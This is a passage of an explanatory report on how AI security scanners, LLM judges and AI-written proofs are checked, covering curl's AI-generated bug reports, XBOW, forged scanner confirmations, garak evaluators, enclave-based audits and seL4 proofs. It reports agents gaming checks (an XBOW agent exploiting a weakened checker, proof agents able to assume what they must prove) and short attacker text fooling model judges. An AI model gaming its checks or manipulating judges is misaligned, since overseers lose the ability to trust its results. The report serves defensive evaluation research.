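| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backward, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Of these 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, which is close to the firms' 94.2%, but only 5 (11%) described a vulnerability. The maintainers therefore assessed nine reports for each vulnerability they confirmed. Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but far too often classify bugs as vulnerabilities. The project had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11% is somewhat lower than it would have been under the old threshold.

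curl is only one project and can't represent all the maintainers who receive reports directly. It is also unusual because people and tools have searched it for flaws for years, so those that remain may be mostly trivial. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a check of 97 scanner findings rated high or critical, in which 85 met the criteria for disclosure, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid. The difference from curl's results suggests that unreviewed reports are much more useful when the claimed severity is high, although a check of 97 selected findings has the same weakness as the 94.2% figure.

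Curl's maintainers did the work a firm would have done on the other route. Stenberg filed the 45 reports one by one over several days to avoid swamping the team. He found the reports far too long. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote about them. He was glad to have the flaws reported, but thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

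## Scanners that confirm their own findings

curl's maintainers had to sort 45 reports by hand because nobody had checked them first. Many scanners, programs that look for security flaws automatically, now try to do that checking themselves. They attack the suspected flaw and report it only if the attack works. The customer's protection against false alarms then depends on whichever part of the scanner decides that an attack worked, and on how easily that part can be fooled.

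### Taking the decision away from the agent

In the simplest design, the language model that carries out an attack also reports whether it succeeded. *ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on web applications from a public test suite. About 58% of the successes claimed by a system that pursued several lines of attack in parallel were false (precision 0.422), compared with about 81% for a simpler agent with the same tools (precision 0.193). An agent attacking over the network can see the application's responses but not what happens to its files or database, so it often has to guess whether the attack worked.

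ULYSSES, the system that Oke and colleagues built, uses a separate program to decide whether an attack worked. Before the attack, random secrets are placed where an outsider shouldn't be able to reach them, such as in a protected file or a database row. An agent that claims to have read the file must submit the contents, and the program reports only whether they match the secret. For attacks that make the target run a command or send out data, the program waits for a connection from the target. The agent can't fake this connection because it runs on a different machine and network rules block it from the program's listening ports.

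Oke and colleagues put the precision of this design at 1.000 "by construction", which is a claim about the design rather than a measurement. They also note that the program detects the effect but not the cause, so an agent that obtains the secret through some other flaw passes as well. Team Atlanta had a similar problem in DARPA's final, where it matched real crashes to the wrong reports. When Oke and colleagues tell the agent which flaw to test, ULYSSES therefore also compares the successful request with the description of that flaw. The program recognizes only eight effects, all on the server, so it can't confirm a flaw that harms visitors' browsers or makes the site unavailable.

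*AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) describes a similar approach at XBOW, a company whose AI agents look for flaws in web applications. The language model supplies evidence, and ordinary code checks it. If an agent claims that it can make a database run the agent's commands, XBOW asks it for two requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and another for five. XBOW's code then sends both and times the replies. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that XBOW's tool was the first non-human to top the US leaderboard of the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, with 285 reported vulnerabilities.

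In his talk, Dolan-Gavitt describes a trade-off between false alarms and missed flaws. To confirm that an agent can read any file on a server, XBOW could ask it for a request that returns one well-known file, but this lets through more false claims. Asking for a script that returns whichever file the tester names rejects more real flaws. The agents also found ways to pass a check without finding a flaw. In one case, XBOW's engineers had switched off a browser protection inside the checker, and the agent exploited this. Planted random strings are fairly robust against such tricks, but they can't distinguish a flaw from an intended feature. Many home storage devices, for example, deliberately let their users read every file.

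Other systems vary in how much evidence they require. In *AEGIS* (2026), which generates attacks for cyber-defense exercises, the agent has to create a file on the target. The system then checks for the file through the software that manages the virtual machines, so it doesn't rely on the agent's report. *Verify Before You Fix* (2026) requires less evidence. Its pipeline writes a test program for each suspected flaw, makes up to five attempts, and counts a single confirming observation as success. If each attempt had a 2% chance of a spurious confirmation (an invented figure), the chance of at least one in five independent attempts would be about 10%.

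### What makes a confirmation forgeable

These designs mainly guard against an agent that is mistaken or cheats. In their preprint of September 2026, Fujiyama and Shamim ask whether an attacker who controls part of what the scanned system sends back can make a scanner confirm a flaw that isn't there. The attacker might have taken over a service that supplies part of the reply, or just have an account on a shared system that displays users' text. False confirmations could make a real finding harder to notice, or lead users to ignore the scanner's alarms.

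The scanner in the study tests APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. It generates attacks, has a language model judge the results, tries to confirm the findings with fixed rules, and measures the outcome. The rules take precedence over the model's judgment. The scanner reports a finding as fact if a rule has confirmed it, and as opinion if only a model has judged it.

Fujiyama and Shamim predict whether an attacker can forge a confirmation by asking two questions about the procedure that makes the decision. Let *R* be 1 if data that the attacker can write reaches the procedure, and 0 if it doesn't. Let *K* be 1 if the attacker can know the value that decides the outcome, and 0 otherwise. Then

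*G* = *R* × *K*

and the confirmation is forgeable if *G* = 1.

Suppose a scanner tests whether an online shop reveals one customer's address to another. It could search the shop's reply for words that usually appear near an address. An attacker who can write part of the reply can also look up those words in the scanner's public code, so *R* and *K* are both 1. The tester could instead create a customer whose address is a new random string and search for that string. The attacker's text still reaches the check, but the attacker doesn't know the string, so *K* is 0. For some other flaws, the tester can wait for the target to contact the tester's own server, where the attacker can't write anything, so *R* is 0.

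The criterion applies equally to fixed rules and language models. A model judge that reads the reply also reads the attacker's text, and its decision depends only on values the attacker can know. Fujiyama and Shamim therefore set *R* and *K* to 1 for model judges. Replacing a model judge with a fixed rule makes the decision repeatable, but an attacker can still forge it if the rule reads the same text.

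### How well the criterion predicts forgery

Of the scanner's 15 confirmation mechanisms, 9 were forgeable, and the criterion identified all of them. Fujiyama and Shamim then tried it on 16 mechanisms they had held back. They read each one's source code, predicted whether it was forgeable, and recorded a hash of the predictions before writing any attacks. All 16 predictions were correct, but only 13 were correct under the attacker model they had originally assumed, so the perfect score depends partly on the choice of attacker model.

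The largest test used nuclei-templates, a public collection of scanner checks with more than 1,600 contributors. Nearly 96% of the collection's 12,203 confirmation mechanisms read only what the scanned host sends back. The criterion was right on 99.9% of the 10,925 mechanisms that Fujiyama and Shamim could score.

That percentage makes the test look harder than it was. The criterion called 10,340 mechanisms forgeable, and Fujiyama and Shamim constructed a successful forgery for all but 15. It called the other 585 unforgeable, which was correct by definition because the study assumes that an attacker can't write to the channels those mechanisms read. Calling every mechanism forgeable would have been right 94.5% of the time. The study also tested the forgeries only against the checks' written specifications, not against live hosts. The number of forgeries is worrying and matters more than the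 accuracy, because more than 10,000 public checks would accept a reply that an attacker could have written.

In a small live test, Fujiyama and Shamim used their own machine to send five invented replies to the scanner they were studying. The scanner confirmed three as vulnerabilities, although none of the five disclosed any data.

### Fixed rules against model judges

Fujiyama and Shamim found that a fixed rule was easier to fool than model judges. They compared the rule with eight judges, all small models with freely downloadable weights and 6.7 to 16 billion parameters, as they gradually increased the share of the reply that the attacker could write. They defined the breaking point as the share at which false confirmations had reached half of their total rise. The rule's breaking point was 2%, compared with a median of 50% for the judges.

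That median covers only the five judges that the attacks fooled. The other three, all models specialized in code, hardly changed their verdicts. But these attacks came from a fixed list. When Fujiyama and Shamim searched for the shortest text that would work in each case, they fooled all four judges they tried, each in 67% to 75% of 12 cases. One of the four had been the most resistant to the fixed list. The median length of the successful texts ranged from 20 to 79 characters, depending on the judge, compared with 3 characters for the scanner's own rule.

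A judge can also accept little forged evidence simply because it confirms fewer findings overall. On unaltered evidence, the judge that accepted the fewest forgeries confirmed only 61% of the findings that the scanner's rules had confirmed. Another judge confirmed 97% of them but also accepted 29% of the forged evidence.

Rewriting the rule didn't solve the problem. Fujiyama and Shamim wrote six versions of one check, which looks for sensitive data that anyone can read without logging in. In 88% of cases, a harmless English sentence fooled the two versions that searched the text for words. The sentence didn't fool the two versions that analyzed the structure of the reply, but a single added data field did in 80% of cases. The last two versions looked for values shaped like a password or key. The sentence didn't fool them either, but they raised alarms on 79% and 66% of unaltered replies,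 because many harmless identifiers have the same shape. All six versions base their verdicts on a reply that the attacker can partly write.

### Adding a second opinion

Adding a panel of judges to a rule that is easy to forge doesn't make confirmations harder to forge if either one can confirm a finding. Fujiyama and Shamim tested a version in which the rule decides first and the panel examines whatever the rule doesn't confirm. Attackers forged confirmations from the rule alone in 97% of attempts, from the panel alone in 6%, and from the combination in 99%.

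The combination accepts a finding if either the rule or the panel confirms it. An attacker therefore has to fool only one of them, so the combination can't be harder to forge than its weaker part. Under attack, adding the panel only lets through some forgeries that the rule had rejected. The combination is also good at confirming real flaws, because the rule can still confirm a flaw that the panel misses. Requiring both to agree improved robustness but confirmed none of these findings.

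The panel decided by majority vote. Its six judges together confirmed 55% of the findings that the rules had confirmed, while the best single judge confirmed 97%. Stricter judges outvoted the more lenient ones, and larger panels did no better than smaller ones. The verdicts also depended on which judges were on the panel. Replacing some of them changed the verdict on 6 of 34 findings, though the evidence was the same, while asking the same panel again changed only 0.3% of its verdicts. Fujiyama and Shamim therefore recommend that anyone who reports a panel's results also list its exact members.

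They also tested whether judges from the same family agree more often, using kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In a panel of six somewhat larger judges, kappa was only 0.040 higher for same-family pairs than for other pairs. Randomly shuffling the family labels would produce a difference at least that large about 30% of the time. Removing a single judge could change the whole panel's kappa by more, up to 0.066.

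This is weak evidence that lineage doesn't matter, because only 4 of the 15 pairs of judges shared a family. The family labels are also debatable. The study counts the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek made it by training a Qwen model further, and three of the other judges were Qwen models. Judges can also agree because they are all right, so agreement alone doesn't show whether related models make the same mistakes.

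### Moving the decisive value

The criterion suggests remedying this by basing the decision on a value that the attacker can't write or know. The scanner already had several mechanisms of this kind. One puts a new random value in each request and looks for it in the reply. Another waits for the target to contact the tester's server. A third stores a value on the target and reads it back through a separate, authorized request.

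Not every flaw allows such a test. Fujiyama and Shamim therefore let the scanner confirm a finding if at least one protected mechanism fires or at least two forgeable ones do. This reduced the attackers' success rate from 97% to 0% over 1,932 attacked cases. But it also reduced sensitivity, the share of positive findings confirmed, from 100% to 18% on the 39 findings the original rules had confirmed in real scans.

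A third verdict, "escalate", recovers the lost findings. If a mechanism has fired but the evidence doesn't meet the new standard, the scanner passes the finding to a person and suggests a test that would settle it. The table compares the designs.

| How the scanner confirms a finding | Forged under attack | Observed findings confirmed | Observed findings sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 97% | 100% | 0% |
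| Panel of judges | 6% | 55% | 0% |
| Rule or panel | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Protected value or two signals | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| The same, with escalation | 0% | 18% | 82% |

The protected mechanisms contributed less than the headline result suggests. Used alone, they confirmed none of the 39 observed findings. All seven confirmations (18%) came from requiring two signals, both of which an attacker could in principle forge. The study's attacks probably failed because they targeted one mechanism at a time. In another experiment in the study, an attacker who controlled three fields could satisfy a three-part condition in every case.

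Even with no attack under way, the scanner would send 32 of the 39 observed findings to a person. Fujiyama and Shamim write that escalation takes up analysts' attention only during an attack, because the scanner escalated 97% of the attacked evidence and none of the clean evidence. But their clean evidence came only from cases without a finding. There were only 27 of those cases, so by the 3/*n* rule, the result is compatible with an escalation rate of up to about 11% on them. An attacker can also still fill the analysts' queue, even when no longer able to forge a confirmation.

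Even so, the third verdict, escalation, makes sense. A scanner that must choose between "confirmed" and "not confirmed" will report some weakly supported findings as fact or silently drop them. Escalation at least shows the analyst which findings remain unresolved.

### What the study can't settle

The 39 observed findings are those that the scanner's own rules confirmed, so the original rules' 100% sensitivity is true by definition. The study shows that such rules are forgeable, so some of the 39 may be false alarms. If so, the drop to 18% overstates the sensitivity lost to the remedy, and the judges were right to reject some of the findings they appeared to miss. Fujiyama and Shamim prepared 50 findings for two experts to label independently, but published before the experts had done so. In a pilot, a language model labeled 44 of them and agreed with the scanner's rule on 73%. The researchers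 don't treat the model's answers as the truth, because they question machine verdicts.

The evidence is also narrow. All the scans came from one pipeline, and 84% of the 200 cases came from a single teaching application with deliberate flaws. The judges were small models, so the results may not apply to the much larger commercial models that a company would probably use for difficult cases. Shamim works for OmiCore, which develops the scanner, and Fujiyama volunteers there. They published defects in the company's own product, which makes favoritism less of a concern, but they also designed both the remedy and the attacks it withstood.

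The most important limit is the assumption that the scanned host is honest. The host receives the random value in the request and the address of the tester's server in the attack, so a dishonest host can return the value and contact the server. When the host was treated as the adversary, another 569 mechanisms in the public collection became forgeable, leaving none that could not be forged. A company that scans its own servers may accept this risk, but it matters more for a bug-bounty program that automatically checks reports about other people's servers. Planted secrets don't help, because a dishonest host can hand them over.

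### Changing the evaluator in garak

When the target is a language model, the scanner may have nothing better to check than the model's reply. If an attack tries to make a chatbot write malicious code, the reply is the attack's only effect. The scanner must then judge text written by the system it is testing, and such text can be forged to fool both rules and judges. Even without forgery, the result can depend on who reads the text.

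Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured this dependence in garak, a widely used open-source scanner for language models. It sends a model many hostile prompts and reports the attack success rate, the share of prompts that worked. The researchers, who work at Fujitsu, call the part that decides whether a prompt worked the evaluator. If *E*(*x*, *y*) is 1 when the evaluator counts reply *y* to prompt *x* as a success and 0 when it doesn't, then over *N* prompts

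attack success rate = (1/*N*) × sum of *E*(*x*, *y*)

The rate therefore depends on both the model and the evaluator. About 82% of garak's built-in evaluators are rules, such as a search for phrases common in refusals. Such a search can misclassify a refusal as compliance if the model words it differently.

Erez and colleagues ran 25 categories of attack on three models, which gave about 23,000 pairs of prompts and replies. They scored each pair twice, once with garak's own evaluator and once with a judge based on the language model Grok 4.1. The two disagreed on more than 5% of the pairs in 22 categories, and on more than half in six. Because both scored the same pairs, the disagreement came entirely from the evaluators.

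The success rates from two evaluators can differ by at most the share of replies they disagree on. If they disagree on 20 of 100 replies, the rates differ by 20 points when every disagreement goes the same way, and are equal when ten go each way.

Erez and colleagues added a verifier, a judge based on GPT-5.2, to find out which evaluator was better. It had to work out the goal of the attack, inspect the reply, and decide whether the attack had succeeded, without seeing the other evaluators' decisions. Across the 22 unstable categories, garak's evaluators matched its verdicts 72% of the time and the Grok judge 89%, figures the paper calls accuracy. The table gives some of the categories.

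| Category | What the attack tries to obtain | garak's evaluator | Grok judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Support for false claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | Malicious code | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Topic | Discussion of controversial subjects | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Leak Replay | Text memorized in training | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Average of 22 categories | | 72.4% | 89.3% |

Garak's evaluator for misleading claims is right only 2.0% of the time, while random guessing would be right about half the time. Reversing all its answers would bring it to 98%. This looks more like a disagreement over what counts as a success, or a reversed label, than poor text matching. In the "Topic" category, neither evaluator agreed much with the verifier. Erez and colleagues suggest that low scores for both evaluators may mean that the category's definition of success is ambiguous, and that the category may need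 to be refined or removed.

In four categories, including "Leak Replay", garak's evaluator did better than the Grok judge. Replacing only the 17 evaluators whose replacement helped most gave 89.9% overall agreement, slightly above the 89.3% from replacing all of them. The first few replacements raised agreement to 81.9% and added $0.15 per scan, while replacing all of the evaluators added $5.25. A majority vote of three judges scored 88.1%, below the Grok judge alone. As in Fujiyama and Shamim's panel, the weaker judges could outvote the best one.

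### Who checks the verifier

The verifier is another language model, so its agreement with the Grok judge could partly reflect tendencies the two models share. Both also used a general description of a successful attack, whereas garak's rules often test for something narrower, so some of the Grok judge's advantage may come from using a definition closer to the verifier's.

Erez and colleagues checked the verifier against labels that the paper's first author gave to 200 of the replies. The verifier agreed with 93% of the labels. It counted 10 failed attacks as successes and missed 4 successful ones. Seven of the 10 false successes were in two categories, one about encoded text and the other about control codes for computer terminals. The check isn't independent, because the annotator was an author, and one person's labels can't show how often people would disagree. The sample also averages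 only eight replies per category across 25 categories, too few to show in which categories the verifier is reliable.

A more direct check would score each evaluator on replies that people have already labeled. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes such a report for the scanner's own evaluators. The report includes their precision and, where there are enough samples, confidence intervals for a combined score.

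The Grok judge leads garak's evaluators by 16.9 percentage points, and the verifier's measured error rate of 7% is slightly too low to eliminate that lead. In the worst case, every verifier error falls on a reply where the verifier agreed with the Grok judge and not with garak's evaluator, so each correction lowers the judge's score and raises the evaluator's. A 7% error rate would then reduce the lead by 14 points, to about 3, and a rate above about 8.5% could eliminate it. The 7% figure comes from 14 errors in 200 replies, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

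## Trusted hardware and small proof checkers

Erez and colleagues had to use one AI model to check another's judgments. Two designs avoid this by reducing how much anyone has to trust. In attested execution, a chip signs a record of which software and data produced a result. In the other design, the tool supplies a proof of its verdict, called a certificate, and a small program checks it.

### How attested execution works

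Suppose a company sells an AI code scanner and claims that it missed only 3% of the vulnerabilities in a secret test. Customers have to trust that the company ran the real test on the model it sells and reported the score correctly. An outside tester could run the test, but the company would have to give the tester the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If the tester sent the test to the company instead, the test would no longer be secret.

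Attested execution lets both sides send their secrets to a machine that neither can look into. It starts with secure boot, in which each piece of software checks the signature on the next piece before running it. The machine also measures the software as it starts. Each stage hashes the next one and adds the hash to a running value,

*m*_new = *H*(*m*_old ‖ *H*(next component))

where *H* is a hash function. Changing any component changes the final value, which is called the measurement.

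The software then runs in an isolated execution environment, or enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that no other software can read, including the cloud provider's. The software inside must not allow remote login, because an administrator could log in and change it after the measurement.

The chip signs the measurement with a private key derived from secrets burned in at the factory, and the chip's maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The signed report includes a random number chosen by whoever requested it, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. It also includes a public key that the enclave has just generated. Only that enclave can decrypt data encrypted with this key.

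A measurement means little to someone who doesn't know which software it stands for. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) solves this with reproducible builds. Anyone can compile the published source code, get exactly the same files, and calculate the measurement to expect. The chip's firmware is closed, so users can't check it this way and have to trust the maker.

### An audit inside an enclave

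Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for testing AI models this way. The enclave starts from public software and publishes a signed report. The model's owner and the auditor each check the signature and compare the measurement with the one they expect. The owner then encrypts and uploads the weights, and the auditor does the same with the test questions and the scoring code. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can tamper with the other software, and produces a single overall score. In simplified form, the chip signs

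(*m*, *H*(*M*), *H*(*T*), *R*)

where *m* is the measurement, *M* the model, *T* the test and *R* the score. The enclave publishes the signed statement in a public log and shuts down. (The paper's pseudocode leaves *R* out of the signed data, presumably by mistake, since anyone could then attach a different score.)

When customers use the model, a new enclave loads it, hashes it, and stops if the hash doesn't match the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit score. If the verdict on a function was "safe", a customer could later prove in court which model produced that verdict, on which code, and how the model scored in the audit.

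A third party can check all this with the log, the chip maker's public key and the published source code, without seeing the weights or the questions. Like the hashes on Anthropic's ledger, *H*(*T*) commits the auditor to a particular test without revealing its contents.

The prototype ran on AWS's Nitro Enclaves, which had no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs language models. Schnabl and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarization) and ToxicChat (prompts that may provoke toxic replies).

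| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, model at 16 bits | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

By the paper's own prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU. The enclave slowed the four cores by only a tenth, but it needed a machine that cost twice as much per hour. Newer chips such as Nvidia's H100 extend the protection to the GPU, and Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia's own engineers, put the overhead there below 5%.

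In an optional first step, an enclave compresses the model and attests that the small version came from the large one. The owner can then have the small version audited and sell the large one. The attestation proves where the small model came from but not that the two behave alike, so a drop in accuracy matters here. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower in the enclave than the full model did on the GPU, partly because of other differences in the set-up.

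### What an attested score leaves open

Attestation establishes that a particular model, test and output belong together, but not that the test is good or the verdict is right. garak's evaluator for misleading claims was unreliable, and running it inside an enclave would have produced the same wrong scores with valid signatures. In the prototype, a small classifier decided which replies were toxic, and the signature shows only that the classifier ran. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem for treaties. Inspectors may be able to verify that a model scored below a limit on a risk test, but someone still has to show that the limit deals with the risk.

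A signed score also doesn't show how many scores the company left out. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one AI developer tested 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. Enclaves could have signed all 27 scores. The auditor knows how many runs there were because it uploads the test for each one, but a customer who sees one score can't know unless every run is in the log.

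A company can also change the instructions, filters or tools around a model without changing its weights. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such changes can make an audit's conclusions misleading. The signed statement can cover some of these parts too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service with a public policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model).

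All of this depends on the hardware being secure. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on such chips, and makers such as Intel and AMD generally don't design their products to stop attackers with physical access. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so that skeptics can choose which signature to trust. This makes the score harder to fake, but it also puts the secrets at greater risk because an attacker needs to break only one of the enclaves to steal them. Cryptographic proofs that a model produced a given output need no trusted chip, but they are orders of magnitude slower.

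### From GPT-2 to a commercial model

In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested enclaves with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for working with other people's private data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which was deliberately small. It used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. Both sides reviewed and signed the code before an H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran it.

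The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest of the time preparing the computation and agreeing to it, although neither the model nor the dataset was secret.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues assessed how ready such methods were. They defined four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Auditors could already work at the lowest level, where they rely heavily on what the company tells them. Hardware attestation belongs to the highest level, which is meant to detect deliberate deception by the company. They considered that level infeasible at the time, but possibly achievable by late 2027 if large investments began soon. They also noted that OpenMined's software had been tested in enclaves only on small systems that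 weren't in production.

That changed in August 2026, when *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test of a commercial Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, tested it on unreleased prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. The enclave ran on an H100 in Google's cloud.

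In *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on this pilot, Trask and colleagues describe several gaps in the protection. The plan was to let each side hide parts of its code, as long as those parts called only approved functions that couldn't send data out. Google's model depended on proprietary functions that were too hard to replace, so AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the build of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys.

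The most awkward gap in the pilot is that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, and the testers wanted to keep it from seeing their questions. The pilot still protected the testers better than a promise not to log their prompts would have. A skeptical outsider would want a different company to run the cloud, or at least to verify the report.

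### Proofs that a small program can check

Attestation is useful when people can't check a result directly and need to know how it was produced. People can check a proof of vulnerability directly, whichever program produced it. A tool can support a verdict of "safe" with a certificate.

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2011) set out the general idea in *Certifying Algorithms*. A certifying algorithm returns a witness along with its answer, and a separate checker accepts the answer only if the witness proves that it is correct for the given input. The checker should be simple enough that people can be confident it works. If it does, a bug in the algorithm may produce a witness that the checker rejects, but it can't get a wrong answer accepted.

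For example, suppose a tool claims that nobody can get a payroll file from a server without passing an access check. The tool describes a request that returns the file using three true-or-false statements: *f* (the server answered from its cache), *t* (the request carried a token) and *c* (the user passed the check). It then writes down how the server works, plus the attack:

```
1. f or c        requests not answered from the cache go through the check
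2. not f or t    the cache answers only requests with a token
3. not t or c    only users who passed the check have tokens
4. not c         the attack: the user never passed the check
```

The attack is possible if some combination of *f*, *t* and *c* makes all four lines true. The tool claims that there is none, and proves it in three steps:

```
5. not f or c      from 2 and 3
6. c               from 1 and 5
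7. contradiction   from 4 and 6
```

Each step uses a rule called resolution. If one line contains a statement and another contains its negation, the rest of the two lines can be joined with "or". The statement is either true or false, so at least one of the remainders must be true. Line 5 eliminates *t*, line 6 eliminates *f*, and line 7 eliminates *c*, which leaves nothing that could be true.

The checker only confirms that each new line of the proof follows from the two lines it cites, which takes a few dozen lines of code. With three statements, anyone could instead try all eight combinations of true and false, but a formula describing a real program can have millions of statements. For some formulas, however, even the shortest resolution proof is impractically long.

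### Proofs written by AI systems

Proof assistants apply the same idea to much richer claims about software. The user writes a theorem and a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Finding the proofs has been the labor-intensive part. The original verification of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, took about 20 person-years.

In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, AutoReal-Prover, to write such proofs. They tested it on 660 theorems about seL4 and kept the existing proofs of those theorems out of the training data. Two groups of the theorems are directly about security, one on access control (which programs may use which resources) and one on noninterference (whether one program's activity can affect what another observes). A proof counted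 only if the Isabelle proof assistant accepted it and it contained no placeholders for missing steps.

| Theorems | Attempted | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, all categories | 660 | 341 (51.7%) |
| seL4, access control | 84 | 47 (56.0%) |
| seL4, noninterference | 233 | 101 (43.3%) |
| Three cryptography projects | 451 | 243 (53.9%) |

The best earlier success rate on seL4 was 27.06%, on a different selection of theorems. AutoReal-Prover's rate of nearly 50% would be alarming if people had to trust its proofs unchecked, but its failures are harmless because Isabelle rejects the faulty proofs. A rejected proof leaves the theorem unproved, which doesn't mean that seL4 is insecure.

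A much larger model did better on a different set of proofs. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, running in a general coding agent, up to 30 attempts at each theorem. The agent proved all 217 of the theorems about the standard libraries of Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. These theorems establish that programs can safely use the libraries' "unsafe" code, which the Rust compiler can't fully check.

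People had already published proofs of these theorems, so they may have been in the model's training data. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) warns that this may inflate success rates on public proofs. If the model memorized the proofs, its 100% success rate would be a poor predictor of its performance on new software, but the 217 proofs would be just as valid.

### What remains to be trusted

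The kernel has to be correct, and so does the software around it that decides what counts as a finished proof. Proof assistants let users assume a statement without proving it. This is useful for work in progress, but it would let an agent assume whatever it was told to prove. Kan and colleagues therefore block edits that add placeholders or new assumptions, and check that the agent hasn't dropped or altered any theorems. In Lean, another proof assistant, an omitted proof produces only a warning. *PerMIT* (2026), which presents a design for protecting AI agents' memory, therefore relies on a printed list of everything its theorems assume.

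The specification, the formal statement of what the program should do, is harder to check. The kernel can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches what people wanted. In the payroll example, according to line 3, only users who passed the check have tokens. If users can share tokens, that line is false for the real server, so the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to that server. A proof about source code also depends on the compiler translating the code faithfully.

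A specification can also miss an attack by assuming that it won't happen. The flawed packet code in the account of DARPA's competition trusted each packet's stated length. Someone could prove that `print_name` never reads outside the packet if the stated length is no greater than the real one. The theorem would be true, but the code would still be vulnerable because an attacker can send a packet with a false length. A specification can also omit a security property, such as who may read the payroll file.

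In both the seL4 and the Rust tests, the AI systems had to prove theorems that people had written. Newer systems also write the specification. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), the user describes the requirement in ordinary language, and AI agents produce the program, the formal specification and the proof. Users don't need to trust the model to rely on the proof, but they still need to trust its choice of what to prove. One of the resulting programs passed all 265 tests that the researchers ran on it. Such tests can reveal that a specification departs from the requirement, but a language model wrote these tests too.

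*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) takes a similar approach to finding memory errors. AI agents infer what each function requires and guarantees, and a conventional tool searches for inputs that break those rules, within a fixed limit on execution length. The tool checks each function separately, using the inferred guarantees in place of any other functions it calls. If an agent infers a guarantee that a function doesn't always meet, the tool may miss errors in every function that relies on that guarantee. The system has further checks to catch such mistakes, including running the code on the inputs the tool finds, but this can confirm only errors that the search has already found.

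A specification is easier to read than a proof because it is usually much shorter, but readers can overlook what is missing from it. Planting a flaw in the code tests for such omissions more directly. If someone deletes the access check from the server and the tool can still prove the new version "safe", the specification doesn't cover the access check.

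## Checkers that share code, tools or specifications

A program that writes proofs and the kernel that checks them share a specification. Tools and checkers can also share source code, a compiler, or an unwritten assumption, and any of these can make their errors correlated.

### How correlation raises the joint miss rate

Suppose a scanner misses a share *p*₁ of real flaws. A separate checker examines the same code and misses a share *p*₂, so a flaw goes unnoticed only if both miss it. If *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

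share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If the errors are independent, *r* is 0 and the formula reduces to *p*₁*p*₂. The rest of the formula is the excess due to correlated errors, and it follows from the definition of correlation. The table assumes that there are 1,000 real flaws and that each checker misses 10% of them.

| Correlation *r* | Flaws missed by both | Scanner's 100 misses that the checker catches |
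|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (1%) | 90 |
| 0.1 | 19 (1.9%) | 81 |
| 0.5 | 55 (5.5%) | 45 |
| 1 | 100 (10%) | 0 |

Correlation between misses matters more when both parties are very reliable. If each misses 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the rate at which both miss, from 1% to 1.9%. If each misses 0.1% of the time, the same correlation raises that rate from 1 in a million to about 101 in a million.

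### Twenty-seven programs for one task

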